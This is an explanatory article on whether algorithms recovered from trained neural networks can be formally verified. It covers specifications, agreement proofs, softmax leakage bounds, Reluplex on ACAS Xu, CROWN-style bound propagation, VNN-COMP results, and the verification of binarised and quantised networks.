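# Can discrete algorithms recovered from trained networks be formally verified?

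## What it means to prove something about a trained network

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a program does what it should on every input it might receive. It is nearly as old as programming. In 1949, Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer, as Albarghouthi (2021) recounts in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. Neural networks are hard to verify in this way. Their behaviour comes from a training procedure that adjusts a large collection of numbers until the outputs look right, rather than from instructions a person wrote. Most of the tasks people use them for also have no definition of a right answer that a proof could use. Albarghouthi calls a full proof of correctness unrealistic in deep learning, because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat.

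That objection doesn't apply to some networks. Researchers train small networks to add, sort or find the largest number in a list, tasks for which a right answer can be defined in one line. When they reverse-engineer such a network, which is called mechanistic interpretability, they sometimes find what looks like a step-by-step algorithm that a programmer would write, except that the network carries it out only approximately, in real-valued arithmetic. The questions are whether this structure makes it easier to prove things about the network, and what people have proved so far.

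### What the network computes

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds a constant. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Several of these steps in a row are equivalent to a single step of the same kind, so designers put a nonlinear function between them. The most popular is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Albarghouthi's smallest example feeds 2x + 1 into a ReLU, so an input of 3 gives 7 and an input of −3 gives 0. A ReLU layer is many such units side by side. The resulting function is piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and verification tools rely heavily on this property.

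A network that picks one answer from several gives each candidate a score, called a logit, and chooses the candidate with the highest logit. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers, so a positive margin means the network answers correctly.

Much of the work on recovered algorithms concerns transformers, the design behind large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, digits or single characters. It looks up each token in a table that supplies a list of numbers, the token's embedding, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. Attention then moves information between positions. For each position the network computes a query, a key and a value, all by multiplying with weights. Matching one position's query against the key at position j gives a score s_j, and the softmax function turns the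 n scores into shares of attention:

a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

The shares are positive and add up to 1. For instance, scores of 2 and 0 become shares of 0.88 and 0.12. In soft attention, the position then receives the average of all the values, weighted by these shares. Theorists often prefer to reason about hard attention, which reads only the position with the highest score, or gives equal weight to the positions that tie for it.

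Attention layers alternate with small ReLU networks, and each adds its output to a running sum at every position, called the residual stream, without overwriting earlier outputs. The logits are computed from the final sum. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) compare hand-built transformers to simple programs without loops, in which each layer sets a few variables that every later layer can use. Training does not guarantee that the sum will be organized this way.

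### Specifications, counterexamples and test scores

A specification states precisely what the output must be for each input, and the domain is the set of inputs the claim is supposed to cover. A counterexample is an input in the domain for which the specification fails. Albarghouthi gives a toy example of a function that adds 1 to its input, with the claim that the result is at most 1 for every input up to 0.1. The input 0.1 is a counterexample because the function returns 1.1.

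A proof about a trained network applies only to the inputs in its stated domain, which is easy to overlook. Proving that a network finds the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 does not prove that it finds the largest number in any list, because the proof does not cover lists of five numbers.

Programs that search for such proofs are called verifiers. Many use an SMT solver such as Z3, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. The user gives the solver constraints that describe the network and the domain, along with the opposite of the desired claim, namely that the network's answer is wrong. If all the constraints can hold at once, the solver's solution is a counterexample. If they cannot, no counterexample exists and the claim is proved.

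A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false statement. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Unsoundness is worse than incompleteness, which only means that the verifier sometimes gives up. *SoundnessBench* (2024) warns that implementation bugs can make a verifier unsound even when its underlying method is sound. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that exact answers are possible in principle for piecewise-linear networks. Attention is harder because softmax uses exponentials and computing the scores involves multiplying one computed quantity by another.

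A test score estimates how often a network errs on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. A network that errs on one input in 10,000 still has about a 37% chance of a perfect score on 10,000 random tests. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, says verification answers "with a certificate rather than a test-set score". The certificate covers every input in the declared set.

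A theorem about a network can also guarantee that it is right on at least a certain share of its domain, rather than all of it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove theorems of this kind in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They look for compact proofs, which take less computation to check than running the network on every input. The risk is that such a proof gives only a vacuous bound, one that is true but too weak to be of interest, such as a guarantee of at least 0% accuracy.

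### The original network, a recovered program or an altered network

A claim to have "verified a network" may rest on a proof about the unmodified trained network, a program recovered from it, or an altered version in which researchers replaced or retrained parts until a proof became feasible.

Gross and colleagues prove bounds on the accuracy of the trained weights themselves, for small transformers that find the largest of four numbers. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, mostly prove results about recovered programs. They trained small networks to do arithmetic by moving over a grid of symbols, extracted a finite-state controller from each, and proved that the controllers add and multiply correctly at any length. The proofs apply to the networks themselves only under assumptions about stability, for which the evidence is experimental. Somani (2026),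 in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, altered the network the most, replacing some of the attention in a model the size of GPT-2, an early language model, with short symbolic programs. Somani then verified a circuit in the altered model, meaning a subset of its components said to carry out one behaviour. The paper describes the verified object as "not the unmodified model".

The gap between a network and a program recovered from it is the easiest one to overlook. A proof that the program adds correctly does not show that the network does, because the proof uses only the program's text. The proof would still be valid if the network were replaced with one that had random weights.

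The remaining step is an agreement proof, which shows that the network and the program give the same answer on every input in the domain. If the program has been proved correct, the network is then also correct on every input that both proofs cover. Albarghouthi describes the same kind of agreement between two networks, where an engineer wants to replace a large network with a smaller one, and thinks the two are very unlikely to agree on every possible input.

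Even a close resemblance between a network and a program does not prove that they agree. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, the first of a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They wrote a RASP program that counts, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur exactly as often as it does. They then trained a transformer on the same task, also rewarding it for attending where the program would. The transformer reached 99.9% test accuracy, and its attention maps look much like the program's, which is good reason to believe that it does something close to what the program does. But it gave wrong answers on the remaining 0.1% of the test, where the program gives the right ones, so it is impossible to prove that the two agree over any domain that contains those inputs.

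An agreement proof is a proof about the network, so extracting a program does not remove the need to reason about the weights. Extraction may make that reasoning easier, because the proof only has to show that the network stays close to a correct program, rather than show directly that the network is correct.

### Why being almost discrete might help

A network is near-discrete if its internal values or choices are close, but not equal, to a finite set of options. For example, a unit might output 0.02 or 0.97 where a programmer would have written 0 or 1. Replacing each value or choice with the nearest option gives an idealised model, a version of the network in which the proposed algorithm holds exactly. The proof must then show that the idealised model is correct, which is ordinary reasoning about an algorithm, and that the network never deviates from it enough to change the answer.

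Suppose the idealised logits on some input are 5, 2 and 1, and the 5 belongs to the correct answer, so the margin is 3. If each of the network's real logits provably lies within 1 of its idealised value, then at worst the 5 drops to 4 and the 2 rises to 3. The margin shrinks by 2, but the correct answer still has the highest logit, which proves that the network is correct on this input.

Now suppose that the best provable error is 2 per logit. The 5 could then drop to 3 while the 2 rises to 4, so the proof fails. This failure is not a counterexample, because the network may still be right. Both logits might be off by 2 in the same direction, which leaves the gap between them unchanged, or the true errors might be much smaller than the bound.

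If each logit is off by at most ε, the gap between any two logits changes by at most 2ε, so the answer stays the same whenever the margin exceeds 2ε. *Intrinsic-Extrinsic Coupling in Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives an equivalent rule, that changes smaller than half the margin preserve the answer. Papazov and colleagues use a version with two sources of error, in which the margin must exceed the leakage from the idealised state plus twice the rounding error per score. Since the claim covers a whole domain, the smallest margin in it must meet the condition, however large the average margin is.

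The main question is whether the errors stay small enough. Yang and colleagues' *Cookbook* collects results showing that a ReLU or attention layer multiplies an error in its input by at most a constant factor, but the factor depends on the weights and compounds from layer to layer. If it is 10, an error of 0.001 can become an error of 1 after three layers. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has supported work on compact proofs, argues that a proof has to allow for the worst case in every interaction between parts of a network, including incidental ones, and that the bounds loosen until guarantees for large networks become unworkable.

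Unlike a general network, one that computes with discrete values can correct small errors before they build up, as digital circuits do. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) treats values up to 1/4 as false and values from 3/4 upwards as true, and gives a small ReLU layer that outputs exactly 0 for false and exactly 1 for true, which removes any error up to 1/4. Because this layer was designed by hand, anyone writing a proof about a trained network has to check whether the network contains anything like it.

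### How much attention leaks

For attention, the distance from the idealised model has a simple formula. Suppose that one position has score s and that each of the other n − 1 positions scores at least g lower. In the softmax, divide everything by e^s. The leader now contributes 1 to the sum and each of the others at most e^(−g), so the others together receive at most

(n − 1)e^(−g) / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−g)),

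which is less than (n − 1)e^(−g).

Suppose the lead g is 10, so that e^(−g) is about 0.000045. With n = 10 positions, the leak is at most 0.0004, or 0.04% of the attention. For the same network with n = 10,000, the simple bound on the leak is 0.45, and the more exact expression above it gives 0.31. If the values that attention averages all lie between 0 and 1, the error in the result is at most the size of the leak. The clean-up layer just described would remove an error of 0.0004, but 0.31 is more than it tolerates. Reducing the leak to 0.04% at n = 10,000 would take a lead of about 17.

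The leak to other positions never reaches zero, however large the top score's lead g, because e^(−g) is always positive. Soft attention becomes exactly hard only if a mask blocks the other positions, there is only one position, or the computer's arithmetic rounds the other positions' weights to zero.

A trained transformer also cannot keep widening the gap between its highest attention score and the others as its inputs grow. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that with a finite vocabulary the scores stay within fixed limits, so any single position's share of attention must shrink towards zero as the sequence gets longer. They trained an attention head to pick out the largest of up to 16 items. Its attention was sharp at that size but spread out as they kept doubling the number of items. They also fed about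 4,000 tokens of code to Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and found that the difference between the highest and lowest score in a head averaged 5.7. With that difference, a position that can see all 4,000 tokens cannot give any one of them more than about 7% of its attention. An argument that relies on near-discrete attention therefore tends to hold only up to some maximum input length.

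### Checking every input

If the domain is finite, running the network on every input and checking the outputs is a sound and complete method of proof. It requires no understanding of the network, and on a small domain there is little reason to use a more sophisticated method. Somani's smallest tasks have 128 inputs each, and Somani accepts that enumeration is enough to show that the circuit matches its reference program on those tasks. The solver is needed for other questions that involve infinitely many cases, such as whether an answer stays the same under every small continuous disturbance.

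Checking every input becomes infeasible as sequences get longer, because with a vocabulary of 64 tokens, each extra position multiplies the number of inputs by 64. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because that was the longest length at which they could feasibly check every input. The times below assume a machine that checks a million sequences per second.

| Sequence length | Number of inputs | Time to check them all |
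|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.8 million | 17 seconds |
| 5 | 1.07 billion | 18 minutes |
| 6 | 69 billion | 19 hours |
| 8 | 281 trillion | 9 years |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 36,000 years |

Formal verification remains hard to scale even with readable code instead of weights. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) applied a formal verifier to programs extracted from specially designed transformers, but the computation required still limited the correctness checks to small input domains.

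Understanding a circuit's structure can replace checking every input. In an example from ARC, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates takes eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs TRUE. One can confirm this by trying all 256 combinations, or by noticing that the bottom half of the circuit computes the negation of the top half and that the last gate joins the two with an OR, so one of them must be true. The same observation would work on a circuit with 80 inputs, which has about 10^24 combinations.

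An algorithm such as addition ought to work on numbers of any length, so it can't be verified by testing every input. Papazov and colleagues prove that no general procedure can determine what input length is enough to test up to, at least for controllers that read and write on an unlimited grid. They also built a faulty controller for binary addition that matches the correct one on every pair of numbers up to three digits long but stops too early on longer ones. It has 14 internal states, only three more than the correct version. Particular controllers can still be proved correct by induction on the steps of the algorithm, which requires knowing what the algorithm is.

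## Verifying a network without knowing its algorithm: aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known proofs about trained networks concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. An early version stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about running it on certified flight hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, as a possible replacement. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of these networks without reverse engineering how they compute their advice.

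Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and outputs five scores, for "clear of conflict", weak turns to the left and right, and strong turns to the left and right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, the reverse of the usual convention for logits.

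The inputs are continuous, so nobody can check them all. Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which still left gaps between the tested points.

### A head-on encounter

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One of them covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, with both aircraft moving at 960 feet per second or more. In this situation, "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score, which means the network must never output it as the advice. The property applies to 42 of the networks, and they proved it for all 42 in just under eight hours of computing.

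The proof is about the original trained weights and covers every real-valued input in that region. But the property doesn't require the network to choose the correct turn, and at these speeds the aircraft would cover the distance between them in less than a second. The proof also doesn't show that following the advice prevents a collision. Showing that would also require a model of how the aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that to future work.

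A counterexample can also mean that the specification was wrong. One property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 networks, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. Another counterexample revealed a real disagreement with the lookup table, which was to be fixed by retraining.

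### Splitting each ReLU into on and off

To prove the head-on property, the verifier searches the region for an input that violates it, which is one where the score of "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. These conditions and the limits on the inputs are all linear inequalities, and the ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of the problem.

A unit with value z before the ReLU and h after it is either on, so that z ≥ 0 and h = z, or off, so that z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Both cases are linear, so once the verifier has fixed every unit as on or off, the network is a system of linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, can determine whether that system has a solution. If no pattern of on and off units allows a solution, the property is proved.

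With 300 units there are 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90, so trying them all is out of the question. Reluplex, whose name combines "ReLU" and "simplex", puts off splitting for as long as it can:

1. It starts from a candidate solution in which z and h may temporarily disagree.
2. It repairs the violated constraints one at a time. Repairing one may break another.
3. If it has had to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem in two, with the unit on in one half and off in the other.
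4. As it goes, it derives tighter limits on each variable. If these show that a unit's z must be positive, the unit is on and needs no split.

Step 4 mattered a great deal because, after Katz and colleagues split on about 10% of the units, the limits often settled all the others. The head-on property took 52,080 splits across the 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network. General-purpose solvers did far worse than Reluplex. On eight simpler queries, Z3 solved none within four hours, while Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Katz and others later replaced Reluplex with Marabou, a tool that is still in use.

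Nothing in this procedure depends on what the network has learned. The result is a long list of cases, each of them impossible, and reading it would not tell anyone how the network recognises a head-on encounter. (Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding error leaves a small gap in its guarantee.)

### Bounding the output instead of solving for it

Today's leading verifiers mostly do bound propagation, which takes less computation. Given a range for each input, they work layer by layer to the output, computing a range that is certain to contain each unit's value. The simplest version uses intervals.

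The running example in *Reluplex* is a network with one input x and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). Its output, y = h₁ + h₂, is the absolute value of x. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y is at most 1.5. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts y between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The true range is 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it allows both hidden units to equal 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

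The interval bounds get looser with depth. If a second pair of units computes |y − ½|, the true range is 0 to ½, but the interval bound is still 0 to 2, four times too wide. A third pair that subtracts ¼ in the same way makes the bound eight times too wide.

Splitting the original example at x = 0 proves the claim. If x ≥ 0, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. This method is called branch and bound. It computes bounds and, wherever they are too loose to settle the claim, splits the problem and computes them again on each part. The method is complete for ReLU networks because in the worst case it splits on every unit.

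Better bounds reduce the need for splits. Verifiers in the CROWN family bound each unit's output by a linear function of its input rather than by a fixed number. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2, so h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which is the exact bound, without any splits.

A line that bounds the ReLU from below can have any slope from 0 to 1. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, tunes these slopes, and the α in its name refers to them. The β refers to further parameters, which *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) introduced so that the bounds could account for splits without a linear programming solver. This made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster, largely because graphics processors can bound many branches in parallel.

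### What NP-completeness does and doesn't imply

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe the domain and the specification. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but an algorithm that could always quickly find one or show that none exists would also give fast solutions to a large class of other problems that have no known fast method.

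Katz and colleagues argued for this by turning logic puzzles into networks. In the 3-SAT puzzle, one must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "a or b or c", is true. If 1 means true and 0 means false, a network can compute that clause as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three variables are false and 1 otherwise. Finding an input that makes every clause equal 1 is then the same as solving the puzzle.

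A network's inputs can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues added units meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the construction still allows other inputs, such as 0.5, and therefore admits solutions that match no true-or-false assignment. The theorem holds with a repaired proof, but the error shows how an argument about discrete values can fail in real arithmetic. An earlier paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), also repaired the other half of the proof, by guessing which units are on and solving the rest with linear programming.

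Restricting the architecture doesn't make the problem much easier. It is hard even for networks with two layers, according to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), and for networks only four units wide, according to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026).

This hardness result concerns the worst case. Unless many other hard problems turn out to be easy, no verifier will be fast on every ReLU network, but a particular trained network may still be easy to verify. The result doesn't suggest that networks with discrete algorithms are easier to verify, since the networks in the hardness proof are themselves logic circuits. If discrete structure makes verification easier, it must be because the specific algorithm is easy to reason about.

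### What verifiers can do now

Verification tools compete every year in VNN-COMP, where each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool solves a problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Reluplex had timed out on one of these problems, which concerned a network's behaviour over its entire input range.

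α,β-CROWN won, solving 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track. That 95% is flattering, because 1,080 of the problems involved tiny sentence classifiers. Its results on some of the benchmarks, including several outside the main track, give a better picture.

| Networks | Parameters | What the property covers | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice in a region of encounters | 186 of 186 |
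| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within set limits | 12 of 12 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all pixels | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Small changes to an image | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to an image | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to an image | 125 of 200 |

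The last three benchmarks exclude problems that a basic method could already solve, so their solve rates understate what the tools can do. Even so, parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool solved every problem on a network with 138 million parameters but failed on more than a third of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller.

How hard it is to verify a network depends partly on how its weights implement the function it computes. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks into equivalent ones in which more units can switch between on and off. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved 78% of these problems, and the runner-up solved 35%. Two networks that carry out the same recovered algorithm may therefore not be equally easy to verify.

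The tools also make mistakes. The 2025 competition included 50 problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so a tool that reports a proof for one of them probably has a bug. Two tools reported such proofs, one for 12 of the problems and the other for 18.

α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University had built in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. The competition also adopted a new specification format in which one property can refer to several networks. That is a step towards agreement proofs, at least if someone first writes the recovered program as a network.

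### Local and global properties

Most of the image problems in the competition are about local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for x and every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. A global property instead covers every input the network might receive.

The head-on property lies between the two. It covers more than a single input, but its region is only about one 40-millionth of the input range that the broadest ACAS Xu property covers.

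Local properties dominate partly because specifications are lacking. Once a person has labelled an image, though, it's reasonable to require that imperceptible changes to the image not change the network's answer. A proof that the network meets this requirement doesn't show that the answer is correct, and it covers only that image.

The other reason is computing time. In a small region most ReLUs stay on or stay off, so the verifier has few cases to split and the bounds stay tight. Katz and colleagues tested the robustness of one ACAS Xu network around five inputs. For one of these, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and about four hours with δ = 0.1. They also tried to prove robustness around all inputs at once, which requires two copies of the network side by side, and succeeded only on small networks.

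Even local proofs still take a lot of computation for networks trained specifically to be verifiable. Ladner and colleagues describe one such image classifier that labels 83.5% of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved it both correct and robust on 66.0% of test images and reached the time limit of about 17 minutes per image on another 6.6%.

Local regions suit language poorly. In the competition, a separate language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the sentence classifiers take as input. The proofs cover boxes of these lists but not the language model, and most points in a box don't correspond to any sentence.

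Tasks such as addition or sorting do have a full specification, so the natural goal is to verify the network on every input, though a proof that covers them all may or may not be practical.

### Why transformers are harder

The transformers in the table are very different from the ones people use. They have two or three layers and classify small images with about 60% accuracy, and the proofs allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. They were also shrunk, and one of their standard components was replaced, to make verification feasible.

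That component is layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position to a standard spread by dividing them by a quantity that depends on the input. The replacement, batch normalisation, uses constants fixed once training ends, so it is linear.

Attention adds two further obstacles because it multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and both factors in each product depend on the input. A ReLU is exactly linear in each of two cases, but a product of two varying quantities has no such cases, so splitting its range reduces the error of a linear bound without ever eliminating it.

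The other obstacle is softmax. Suppose attention is divided between two positions, and each score is known only to lie between −1 and 1. Each position's share can then be anything from 0.12 to 0.88. A verifier that bounds the shares separately has to allow for a total anywhere from 0.24 to 1.76, although the shares always add up to 1. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) removes this source of error by computing the exact minimum of any weighted sum of the shares, given a range for each score. But it treats the scores as independent, although in a real network they all depend on the same input.

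In practice, verifying an ordinary transformer usually means giving up completeness. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) uses an exact solver on a toy ReLU network but switches to bound propagation for a transformer with softmax and layer normalisation. To see how much this loses, it compares the largest disturbance proved harmless with the smallest one an attack has shown to be harmful. The true limit lies between them.

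Near-discrete attention should make these bounds tighter, even if the verifier isn't given this property in advance. If one position's score provably stays far above the others throughout the region, its share of attention barely varies, so even a crude bound on the softmax is nearly tight. But the verifier still has to prove this gap in scores from the weights, which means bounding the same products and normalisation that loosen its bounds elsewhere.

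## Networks made of bits: binary, quantised and logic-gate models

Some networks compute with exactly discrete values. They match their idealised model, so a proof has no errors to bound. This makes them a good test of whether discreteness alone makes proof easier. Discreteness helps in some ways, but the network's structure matters far more.

The simplest of these are binarised neural networks, in which every weight and every unit's output is either +1 or −1. A unit adds up its inputs, flipping the sign of those with weight −1, and outputs +1 if the total reaches a threshold and −1 otherwise. These networks suit phones and other small devices because they need little memory and energy.

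### Turning a neuron into clauses

Katz and colleagues turned 3-SAT puzzles into networks to argue that verification is hard. With a binarised network, one can also do the reverse and turn the network into a SAT puzzle, which is like a 3-SAT puzzle but allows clauses of any length. SAT solvers, programs that already handle very large industrial problems, can then be run on it. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) gave the first exact translation of this kind in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*.

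A unit with three inputs and weights +1, −1 and +1 computes s = x₁ − x₂ + x₃. It outputs +1 if s is at least 0.3, a threshold that combines the unit's bias with its batch normalisation constants.

1. The sum s can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, so "s ≥ 0.3" means the same as "s ≥ 1". The real-valued threshold has become a whole number, with no approximation.
2. Each input pushes the sum up or down by 1. If k of the three push it up, then s = k − (3 − k) = 2k − 3, which is at least 1 exactly when k is at least 2.
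3. Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ stand for "this input is +1", and v for "the output is +1". The second input pushes the sum up when it is −1. So v is true exactly when at least two of b₁, ¬b₂ and b₃ are true, where ¬ means "not". This is a counting constraint.
4. Six clauses express the constraint, with ∨ meaning "or". The first three make v true if two of the conditions hold, and the last three make v false if two of them fail:

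(¬b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ v), (¬b₁ ∨ ¬b₃ ∨ v), (b₂ ∨ ¬b₃ ∨ v),
(b₁ ∨ ¬b₂ ∨ ¬v), (b₁ ∨ b₃ ∨ ¬v), (¬b₂ ∨ b₃ ∨ ¬v).

For the inputs +1, −1 and −1, the sum is 1 and the unit outputs +1. In the clauses, b₁ is true and b₂ is false, so the first clause is true only if v is true.

Listing combinations like this is impractical for large units. A unit that activates when at least 51 of its 100 input conditions hold would need about 10²⁹ clauses in each direction. Narodytska and colleagues instead add variables that keep a running count. The variable r(i, j) is true if at least j of the first i conditions hold. This happens if at least j of the first i − 1 hold, or if at least j − 1 of them hold and condition i does too. The 100-input unit needs only about 5,100 of these extra variables.

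The formula for the whole network combines the clauses for all its units, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs. As with an SMT solver, the verifier adds constraints for the domain and the negation of the desired claim. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the claim holds on that domain for the trained network itself. Unlike with Reluplex, no floating-point error weakens the result. To prove that two networks agree, the verifier puts both in one formula, requires their answers to differ, and shows that no solution exists. A recovered program could replace the second network if someone wrote it as a circuit.

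### How long the solving takes

Narodytska and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers, the first with 200 units and the rest with 100 each. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network labelled 95.7% of test images correctly. They checked 200 of these images to see whether changing each pixel by at most one grey level could change the network's answer. The formulas encoding these checks averaged 5 million clauses across their datasets. With a limit of five minutes per image, the solver found a proof or a counterexample for 180 of the 200. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017) presents a similar, independently developed approach that saves work by sharing partial sums between units in the same layer.

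These networks were small, and for some years verifiers for binarised networks scaled worse than those for real-valued ones. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, changed both the solver and the training. Their solver handles counting constraints without expanding them into clauses. It counts how many conditions are known to be true or false, and fixes a unit's output as soon as the count determines it. This change alone made solving more than a hundred times faster.

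The changes to training had an even larger effect. Setting many weights to zero makes a network easier to verify, but the usual method leaves the early layers dense. In one small image network, that method set 81% of all weights to zero but only 16% of those in the first layer, and the solver took an average of 756 seconds per image. Jia and Rinard instead learned which weights to keep separately from the weights' values, which spread the zeros evenly across the layers. This cut the solving time to 0.002 seconds and lowered test accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point.

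Training for a larger network also penalised high thresholds in the counting constraints. A unit that needs 3 conditions to hold is easier to reason about than one that needs 150, because the solver can often determine the output from a few inputs. The average threshold fell from 148 to 2.7, and the average solving time on MNIST fell from over 2,400 seconds to 0.005 seconds. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same penalty cut accuracy from 54% to 35%.

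The table compares their larger networks with real-valued ones of the same architecture. "Proved" is the share of test images for which the verifier proved that the network answers correctly under every allowed change.

| Images and allowed change per pixel | Binarised: time per image | Accuracy / proved | Real-valued: time per image | Accuracy / proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 of the range | 0.11 s | 97% / 92% | 157 s | 99% / 96% |
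| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.12 s | 96% / 78% | 204 s | 98% / 60% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.18 s | 47% / 30% | 366 s | 61% / 41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.18 s | 35% / 23% | 422 s | 43% / 20% |

Jia and Rinard took the real-valued results from an earlier paper rather than rerunning the experiments, so the speed-ups are approximate. The real-valued verifier also timed out on 24% of the images in the second row, which partly explains its low score there. But a speed-up of more than a thousand times is far too large for such differences to explain.

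Discreteness is only part of the reason for this. The larger MNIST network was just as discrete before Jia and Rinard penalised its thresholds, but solving took roughly 500,000 times longer. The penalty sped up solving by making each unit compute something simpler.

Discrete networks can still be hard to verify in the worst case. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) shows that finding an input that produces a given output is NP-complete for binarised networks, as it is for ReLU networks. The proof is simple because a binarised unit can act as a logic gate. For instance, a unit that outputs the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2 computes OR, since the sum is negative only if all three inputs are −1.

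They also found that discreteness does make it easy to check whether covering part of an image with a single-colour patch can change the network's answer. As the colour varies, each first-layer unit flips at most once, and later layers can change only where a first-layer unit flips. With 500 units in the first layer, checking at most 501 colours settles the question for a given patch position, however deep the network is. In a ReLU network, by contrast, later layers can add new points where the slope of the output changes.

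### When rounding makes the problem harder

Many deployed networks are quantised, meaning they store each number in a few bits, typically 4 to 8. Each unit computes an integer sum, divides it by a power of two, rounds down and caps the result.

The methods that work for ReLU networks fail on networks with rounding, because a unit with 8-bit rounding has 256 flat steps instead of two straight pieces. Linear constraints are also much harder to solve in general when the variables must be whole numbers.

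Rounding also lets a network compute functions that its real-valued version cannot. Suppose one unit passes on a whole number x, another halves x and rounds down, and the output is x minus twice the rounded result. Without rounding, the output would always be 0, but with rounding it is 0 for even x and 1 for odd x, which is the last binary digit of x. A proof that the output is always 0 would therefore hold for the real-valued network but not for the quantised one.

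Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that verifying quantised networks exactly can be PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are harder than the NP-complete ones.

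The proof encodes statements of the form "for every a there is a b such that …" by packing all the cases into single numbers. Take the statement that for every bit a there is a bit b that differs from it. The two possible values of a become the two-bit number 01, which the network outputs as a constant. The network's input is another two-bit number, which gives the choice of b in each case. The specification requires the two numbers to differ in every digit. The input 10 satisfies it, so the statement is true.

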